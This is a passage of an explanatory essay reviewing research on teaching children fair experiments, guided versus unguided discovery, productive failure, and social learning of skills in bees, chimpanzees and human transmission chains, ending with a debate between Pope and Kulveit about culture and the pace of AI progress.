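If scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a difference of 6 points between groups gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.6. Because d slightly overestimates effects in small experiments, some studies use a corrected version called Hedges' g. In a study with 40 pupils, the correction reduces the effect size by about 2%.

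Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 studies of teaching the control-of-variables strategy, with 5,355 learners aged 6 to 24. The average effect was g = 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught pupil did better than about 73% of the comparison group. The researchers left out the most extreme results because small samples or unequal groups could explain some of them. With those results included, the average was 0.77.

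In some of the studies, the comparison group used the same equipment as the taught group but was not taught the strategy. In others, it did something unrelated. The advantage of teaching did not differ reliably between the two kinds of study, though it should have been smaller in the first kind if handling the equipment taught pupils much about fair tests. This fits the modest gains in Klahr and Nigam's discovery group, but many of these studies were also too short to show what ten weeks of practice would do.

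The next table shows the average effect of lessons with and without particular features.

| Feature of the lesson | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher creates a cognitive conflict | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Teacher demonstrates good experiments | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Teacher gives feedback on practice tasks | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Teacher states the rule | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Pupils practise with real or virtual equipment | 0.59 | 0.74 |

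Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically reliable. To create cognitive conflict, the teacher gets pupils to see that something is wrong with an experiment without telling them the rule. Anton Lawson and Warren Wollman asked pupils which of two balls would bounce higher, then dropped the balls from different heights. They repeated such unfair tests until the pupils recognised that everything except the ball had to be the same. Perhaps this works well because making an unfair test look wrong supplies the missing signal.

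The table doesn't prove that cognitive conflict is what makes these lessons work. All but one of the studies that used it also used demonstrations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Nobody assigned these features to studies at random, so lessons with a cognitive conflict may also have been better in other ways. Still, stating the rule made no detectable difference, perhaps because children who hear "change only one thing" don't yet see why it matters or what counts as one thing. Simplifying the lesson may not help, because fourth graders later learned less from simplified versions of Chen and Klahr's lesson.

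Low-achieving pupils can also learn the strategy. In experiments by Anat Zohar and colleagues, cited by Schwichow and colleagues, they gained more from teaching than high-achieving pupils did. Lorch and colleagues (2010) didn't find this extra gain in a much larger experiment. It was a randomised trial with 848 fourth graders in 39 classrooms, according to a What Works Clearinghouse review (2012) for the US Department of Education.

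### Discovery with and without guidance

In *Should There Be a Three-Strikes Rule Against Pure Discovery Learning?* (2004), Mayer reviewed research from three decades on other subjects: problem-solving rules, the understanding that pouring water into a different glass doesn't change its amount, and computer programming. In each case, pupils learned more from guided discovery than from unguided discovery.

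Alfieri and colleagues tested this more systematically by combining 164 studies of discovery learning with children, adolescents and adults. In 108 of the studies, one group had to find something out with no guidance or feedback, while another got more explicit instruction. The discovery group did worse on average (d = −0.38). The average learner with instruction outscored about 65% of those without it.

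The other 56 studies tested guided discovery, in which learners got help such as feedback, step-by-step guidance or prompts to explain their reasoning. The average effect was 0.30 in favour of guided discovery, but the comparison groups were mixed. Some had explicit teaching, while others had only a textbook, unguided discovery or no teaching at all. The 0.30 therefore doesn't measure the advantage of guided discovery over good explicit teaching.

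Labels such as "explicit instruction" also cover very different amounts of help. Alfieri and colleagues placed Kuhn and Dean's 2005 experiment among the comparisons that favoured explicit instruction, with an effect of −1.18, although the extra help was a suggestion to focus on one variable. In the same set of comparisons, unguided learners fell further behind learners who studied worked examples (problems with complete solutions), with an effect of −0.63, than behind those who were taught directly, with an effect of −0.29.

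Selective publication may have inflated both averages. For unguided discovery, the effect was −0.67 in leading journals, −0.24 in other journals and −0.01 in unpublished work. For guided discovery, it was 0.35 in leading journals and 0.40 in others, but −0.54 in unpublished studies, where the guided learners did worse. Unpublished studies may be of lower quality, but such large differences make the exact averages hard to trust. Schwichow and colleagues found no reliable difference of this kind in the studies of fair tests.

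One form of guidance is to ask learners to explain things to themselves. Rittle-Johnson (2006) found that both self-explanation and instruction helped children learn and remember a correct procedure. Self-explanation also helped them apply it to new kinds of problem, whether or not they had been taught the procedure. But neither led to greater gains on a separate test of how well they understood the concept behind it.

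### Should pupils try before the lesson?

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in 2006 that teachers should give instruction early. A beginner searching for a solution has to keep the goal, the possible moves and the results so far in mind at once. This can use up working memory, the small store that holds what someone is thinking about, and leave little capacity for learning. A worked example removes the search, so the learner can concentrate on why the solution works. The strong results for worked examples in Alfieri and colleagues' analysis support this argument.

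The psychologist Manu Kapur argues for letting pupils work on a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned, and explaining the concept afterwards. He calls this productive failure. In one version, pupils see how many goals several footballers scored each year and have to invent a way to measure who is most consistent. They rarely arrive at the standard deviation, but by trying they learn what a good measure has to do. In Kapur's experiments, pupils who tried first carried out the procedure about as well as pupils who had the lesson first, and they understood the concept better.

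In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies of this question. On average, trying first led to better conceptual understanding and transfer (g = 0.36). Their estimate rose to 0.87 after a correction for selective publication. Such corrections usually reduce an effect, so the higher figure calls for caution.

They found, however, that instruction first worked better for pupils in second to fifth grade and for general skills, as opposed to concepts in a particular subject. The control-of-variables strategy is a general skill, and most of the children described above were in third or fourth grade, so productive failure does not contradict Klahr and Nigam's findings. Its benefits also depend on the lesson that follows, and pupils who never got the explanation would be closer to the unguided learners in Alfieri and colleagues' analysis.

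The wider dispute continued in 2022, when Lin Zhang and colleagues, including Kirschner and Sweller, argued that policymakers who support inquiry-based science teaching ignore controlled experiments, which in their view favour explicit instruction. Ton de Jong and colleagues replied in 2023 that this reading of the evidence was selective, that guided inquiry often leads to better understanding, and that teachers should combine it with direct instruction. Some of the disagreement is about which studies provide good evidence. A tightly controlled experiment shows what caused the difference but usually covers only a short lesson. A study of a whole curriculum is more realistic but, like an unfair test with ramps, changes many things at once.

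### What children infer from a demonstration

Teaching can also have a drawback that wouldn't show up in a test of the lesson. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. An adult told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. Other children saw her make it squeak apparently by accident, saw the demonstration but had her break off right after it, or saw no demonstration. The children who had the full demonstration played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions than the rest.

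These children probably lost interest because they drew a sensible conclusion from what the adult had left out. If the toy did four interesting things, a helpful adult who knew this would probably have shown more than one. Shafto and Goodman, who also worked on the toy experiment, describe this kind of inference from a teacher's choices. Knowing about the squeak doesn't by itself explain the loss of interest, since the children who saw the accident or the interruption knew about it too.

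Suppose a child initially thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or several. A teacher will certainly stop after one function if there is only one, but might do so only 10% of the time if there are several. After seeing the teacher stop, the child should believe that there is only one function with probability

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

An accidental squeak is about equally likely in either case, so it leaves the probability at 0.5 and gives the child a good reason to keep exploring. The same is true of a demonstration cut short by an interruption.

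The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think such inferences begin very early. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, babies are prepared to treat eye contact, the sound of their own name and the special tone adults use with them as signs that someone is teaching them. They expect to learn something general, such as "toys like this squeak", rather than just a fact about the object in front of them. This would let children learn a lot from a single demonstration. Critics think the signals may simply attract a baby's attention, which would also improve learning.

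If children do assume that a teacher's examples are complete, that assumption makes teaching efficient but also restrictive. A child who sees fair tests only with ramps may conclude that the strategy works only for ramps. Kuhn and Dean similarly worry that direct instruction can be too narrow and limit children's understanding of why and when to use a method. Klahr and Nigam used posters to test whether children could apply what they had learned elsewhere, but they did not test whether the children would explore less.

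A teacher may be able to reduce this drawback by saying "This is one of the things it does," which makes clear that the demonstration is incomplete. The demonstration then no longer gives children a reason to think there is nothing else to find. Bonawitz and colleagues' interrupted demonstration worked in much the same way.

### Matching the help to the child

For children of about eight to ten who don't yet control variables, the evidence favours starting with a short lesson. The teacher can set up an unfair test, ask the children what it proves and then demonstrate a fair one. Most children learn the strategy in a session like this, compared with about a quarter in a session of unguided experimenting. Weeks of practice on different problems should follow, because children may forget the strategy after a lesson alone, and may not apply it elsewhere if they practise on only one kind of problem.

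The help should then shrink as the child improves. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues have found that worked examples help beginners but can hold back more experienced learners, who spend effort on explanations they no longer need. A tutor can follow Wood's rule of giving more help after a failure and less after a success. Researchers use similar methods when they adjust how much of a solution to show a language model, or withdraw hints in stages from networks that learn hidden parities. A child who already tests one thing at a time might need only a new question, and one who has just mastered the ramps might need only the suggestion to pick a single variable. Older pupils learning a concept in a particular subject may gain more from attempting a problem before the lesson.

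## Skills passed from one learner to the next

A child who learns to design a fair experiment usually learns it from a teacher, who learned it from someone else. The first person in any such chain had no teacher. Bengio proposes that groups spread and recombine rare discoveries. To do so, a group needs a source for the first hint, and it must be able to keep a skill that its members rarely find alone.

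### Twenty switches and one right setting

Learning can make a nearly hopeless search feasible even without teaching. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* by imagining animals whose brains each have 20 switches. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings is useful. An animal with 19 switches right does no better than one with none right so, as with hidden parities, a near miss gives no clue to the correct setting.

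Belew (1990) repeated and extended the model in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*. Belew points out that evolution alone can only try settings blindly in this model. With 1,000 animals in each generation, it would take about 1,000 generations to find the winning combination, and mating would then usually break it up.

Hinton and Nowlan therefore let the genes leave some switches open. In the first generation, the genes fix about a quarter of the switches correctly and a quarter wrongly, and leave the rest open. Each animal gets 1,000 random guesses at its open switches and can tell when it has hit on the right setting. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have:

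fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

Here g is the number of guesses the animal used. If even one switch is fixed wrongly, the animal can never succeed and its fitness stays at 1. The table gives the average fitness of animals with no wrongly fixed switches.

| Open switches | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

With learning, animals born with ten switches set correctly do better than animals born with five, so evolution can improve the settings gradually. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. No animal inherits what its parents learned, but animals that start closer to the answer learn it faster and leave more offspring.

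Belew calculates that about two animals in the first 1,000 succeed. Most of their offspring inherit a wrong switch from the other parent, so little changes for several generations. Once two successful animals mate, success spreads quickly. In Belew's simulation, the wrong settings had almost disappeared by generation 25.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the last few open switches barely reduce an animal's fitness, so selection to fix them genetically is weak. About 30% of switches were still open after 500 generations. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation showed how easily evolution favours an ability to learn, rather than showing that learned behaviour becomes genetically fixed.

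### Passing on part of the answer

Belew then added a very simple form of culture. When an animal succeeds, its offspring guess each open switch correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. With ten open switches, about one attempt in 165 succeeds instead of one in 1,024.

The population found the solution sooner, but the first animal to succeed still had to do so by luck, because no other animal could give it a hint. Culture also weakened the pressure to fix switches in the genes, and at one stage about 80% of them were open. An animal with 16 open switches has about a 25% chance of success in 1,000 guesses if its parent passes on the hint, and about 1.5% if not. A population like this would mostly lose the skill if the help stopped.

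The open switches helped when, partway through, Belew changed which setting was correct. The population with culture adapted to a change at generation 25 but not to one at generation 50, because by then its genes had fixed one of the switches involved.

Giving the hint to two random members of the next generation worked less well than giving it to the successful animal's own offspring, because many random recipients had a switch fixed in the wrong position and couldn't use the hint. Giving it to 16 random members worked better than either. Belew acknowledges that the model leaves out how a successful individual would describe its solution and how others would understand the description.

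### Bumblebees and a two-step box

Experiments with real animals test more directly whether a learner can pick up from others what it wouldn't find alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward by itself.

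Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day without a demonstrator, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but no bee did so again. Bumblebees in one study foraged for about eight days on average, and none for more than 22, so 24 days is longer than most would forage in their lives. Bumblebees do explore, though. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which some bees opened a box that needed only one push without having seen it done.

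The researchers also struggled to train demonstrators. Bees readily learned to push the red tab but ignored the blue one, and kept pushing the red tab even while it was blocked. The researchers had to put extra sugar under the blue tab, then gradually remove the sugar while increasing the final reward. Training took about two days.

This temporary reward gave the bees an intermediate target by marking the first step as correct. The people who placed it already knew the solution, so the first hint came from humans, not from a bee that had found the step by chance.

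Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of them learned both steps and opened a box alone, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. They had spent at most 13 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 hours for the colonies without demonstrators. Only two of the five later opened enough boxes to meet the researchers' standard for proficiency.

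The demonstrator's technique for opening the box may have mattered. Some demonstrators made two separate pushes, while others squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. All five successful observers were among the ten who watched the single-movement technique. If technique made no difference, this would happen about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Bridges and colleagues have a plausible explanation, however. An observer that followed closely behind a squeezing demonstrator made nearly the same movements and reached the sugar moments later. The demonstration would then have brought the unrewarded step close enough in time to the reward for ordinary learning to connect them, much as a partial solution can help a language model reach a reward.

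Bridges and colleagues can't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone. They also didn't test whether a colony would keep the skill over time. In temperate regions, bumblebee colonies die out each year and leave only young queens, which may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

*Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning and recombination of components* reports that the wild great tits in this study generally couldn't learn a two-step skill from scratch. They seem to have learned the parts from other birds and then combined them on their own, which is a small-scale version of the recombining that Bengio describes.

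### Chimpanzees and a vending machine

Chimpanzees live much longer than bumblebees, so it is harder to show that they would never find a skill alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let it close.

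The 66 chimpanzees had the machines for three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby. They were clearly interested, since each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts, but none worked the drawer. The machines stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and no ball was ever found inside.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her over two months. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned to use the machine, each after seeing at least nine successes. Another saw 406 successes but never learned.

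Chimpanzees learned in an order that followed who had watched whom. The researchers estimate that each success a chimpanzee watched raised its learning rate by at least 46% of the rate for a chimpanzee that had watched none. The data are consistent with anywhere from 18.5% to 100% of the learning being social, so they show that watching helped but not how much.

The set-up also changed in the second phase. The machine was attached to the mesh of the indoor enclosure, people threw in the balls, and an experimenter handed out the peanuts. A third group with this new set-up but no demonstrator would have shown whether these changes made the task easier.

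### Do apes reinvent their skills?

The primatologist Claudio Tennie and others think that apes can invent most of their skills individually. On this view, each species has a "zone of latent solutions", meaning all the skills its members could work out alone under the right conditions. An ape that watches others learns where to look or which objects matter, and then reinvents the technique. These researchers think only humans copy the technique itself, or "know-how".

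Tennie thinks that demonstrations direct an ape's attention but don't teach it the steps. Some of the best evidence comes from captive apes. Chimpanzees without relevant experience have started cracking nuts and scooping algae, and gorillas have worked out how to eat nettles. Researchers had believed that wild apes had to learn these techniques from one another. In an experiment described in the review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually found all but two of the methods for getting at some food.

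Demonstrations can also fail. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* tested four chimpanzees in six social learning conditions, and none learned the skill.

The vending machine results are harder to fit into this view, because the same chimpanzees had failed for months before they saw a demonstration. But van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the learners copied the sequence of actions or only noticed that the balls and the drawer mattered. Even if the demonstration only drew their attention to these objects and they worked out the remaining steps alone, they would still have needed that help.

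### Choosing whom to copy

In both animal experiments, people supplied the first demonstrators. Human groups can find good methods without outside help, but may then lose them. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this with 3,450 people in 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations, in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022).

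Participants had to sort six images into a hidden order with as few comparisons as possible. They could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The first generation worked alone. Later participants could study people from the previous generation, but only half of the populations could see how well each person had done.

Two methods became common. Selection sort compares the first position with each of the others, then the second position with each of those after it, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbours. If two images swap, the person keeps moving the same image back until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off. Gnome sort needs only five comparisons when the images are already in order, and about 11 on average. But each step depends on the result of the one before, which makes the method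 harder to describe and copy.

Of the 150 people in the first generation, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations that couldn't see scores by the last few generations. Gnome sort dominated eight of the ten populations that could see them. Choosing a successful teacher made up for how often learners failed to copy the better method. Even among people who learned from a high scorer, 65% did not become high scorers themselves. The difference between the two groups of populations supports Cox and Adams's warning that Bengio's proposal depends on selecting good teachers.

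Longer practice only partly substituted for learning from others. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 rounds, as many as four generations combined. They did worse than people who could choose their teachers but better than people who copied without seeing scores. About one in eight people in the first generation found gnome sort alone, so the experiment shows how a group keeps a good method rather than how it reaches one that people would rarely find alone.

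### A machine as the first teacher

For *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues designed a task with a much rarer solution. Players made ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. Players who avoided every loss could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. Those who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

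In 15 all-human populations, just one of 600 participants discovered this strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Another 15 populations had three machine players among the eight members of their first generation. The machines had learned the strategy by reinforcement learning in about five minutes. Participants could see each player's average score but not which players were machines, and 87% of all participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available.

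In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in all four later generations used the strategy, after the machines were gone. The other six populations lost it. Every network was new, so people had to learn a general strategy rather than a particular route. In each later generation, about 30 to 50% of participants also described the strategy in writing.

People who avoided losses never saw the best links, so they missed the evidence they needed to find the better strategy. The machines also settled on the short-sighted strategy at first, but they made many random moves over 20,000 practice rounds and eventually found the better one. Participants in the first generation practised on only six networks, so more time might have helped people too, although Brinkmann and colleagues found no clear sign that those with more practice avoided losses less.

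The researchers had also adjusted the task to get this result. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without the machines, while strategies that required long, exact sequences were too hard to pass on. The experiment shows that people can pass on some strategies they would rarely find alone, but not how common such strategies are outside the laboratory.

### A faster wheel without better understanding

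Learners can pass on a skill without passing on an abstraction. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students in Lille to adjust four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two settings and speeds.

The wheels' average speed at the end of each student's turn rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The students then had to predict which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Their average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so the wheels had improved without the students understanding them better.

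In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This didn't make the wheels improve any faster. A wheel's speed depends on both how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass is, but only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Students whose inherited theory covered one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. Preschool children similarly explored a toy less after a teacher had shown them one of its functions.

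Knowing a good setting for the wheel helps with only one device. The principle that a wheel speeds up more easily when its weight is near the axle is closer to an abstraction, because it also applies to a spinning skater. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when circumstances change. The bees and chimpanzees learned to operate particular boxes, and nobody tested them on different ones. The sorting methods and the strategy of accepting early losses carried over to new problems, so they are closer to Bengio's concepts.

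Understanding may also affect how far a skill can improve. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that sharpen branches with their teeth to make spears. Better biting could sharpen the points only to a limited degree, because it eventually crushes the fibres. To make them sharper, the chimpanzees would have to use some other natural phenomenon.

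Other researchers interpret the wheel experiment differently. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial replication in Lyon, whose researchers concluded that individual reasoning about physical objects also drives improvement. Högberg and colleagues ran their own version with 90 people and saw the same general trends as in Lille. They argue that the task measures what people do, not how they think, so it can't show that participants improved the wheel without causal reasoning.

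Learning from others can also improve understanding. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* reports an experiment in which people tried to find combinations that followed a hidden rule. On the harder version, people who could learn from their group were more likely to state the correct rule at the end. Many of those working alone had seen too few successes to infer it, and 28% had seen none. Other people's lucky guesses supplied the evidence that a lone learner lacked, whereas the students with the wheel could do well by copying a setting.

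### An argument about culture and AI

Two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Jan Kulveit, have disagreed about what human culture implies for the speed of AI progress. Pope was responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities leapt ahead of other animals'. Pope argues that humans made this leap because culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes remain. AI training doesn't discard a model's learning in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

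Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, replies that other animals also pass on what they learn, through means such as imitation and parental teaching, so if that were enough, other species should have advanced rapidly too. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have become a search process of its own once ideas began to spread faster than they died out. A small change could then have had a sudden, large effect, and something similar might happen with AI. Pope answers that animals already pass on as much knowledge as their channels allow. This gives each generation a fixed advantage, but knowledge doesn't build up from one generation to the next.

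The bee and chimpanzee experiments support Kulveit's point that other animals can learn from one another, including skills they had failed to find alone. But neither experiment showed a skill improving as it spread, so both also fit Pope's answer. The sorting experiment gives some reason to doubt that the amount people can pass on is all that matters. Participants in both kinds of population could pass on the same demonstrations and descriptions, but the better method usually prevailed only where learners could see who was worth copying.
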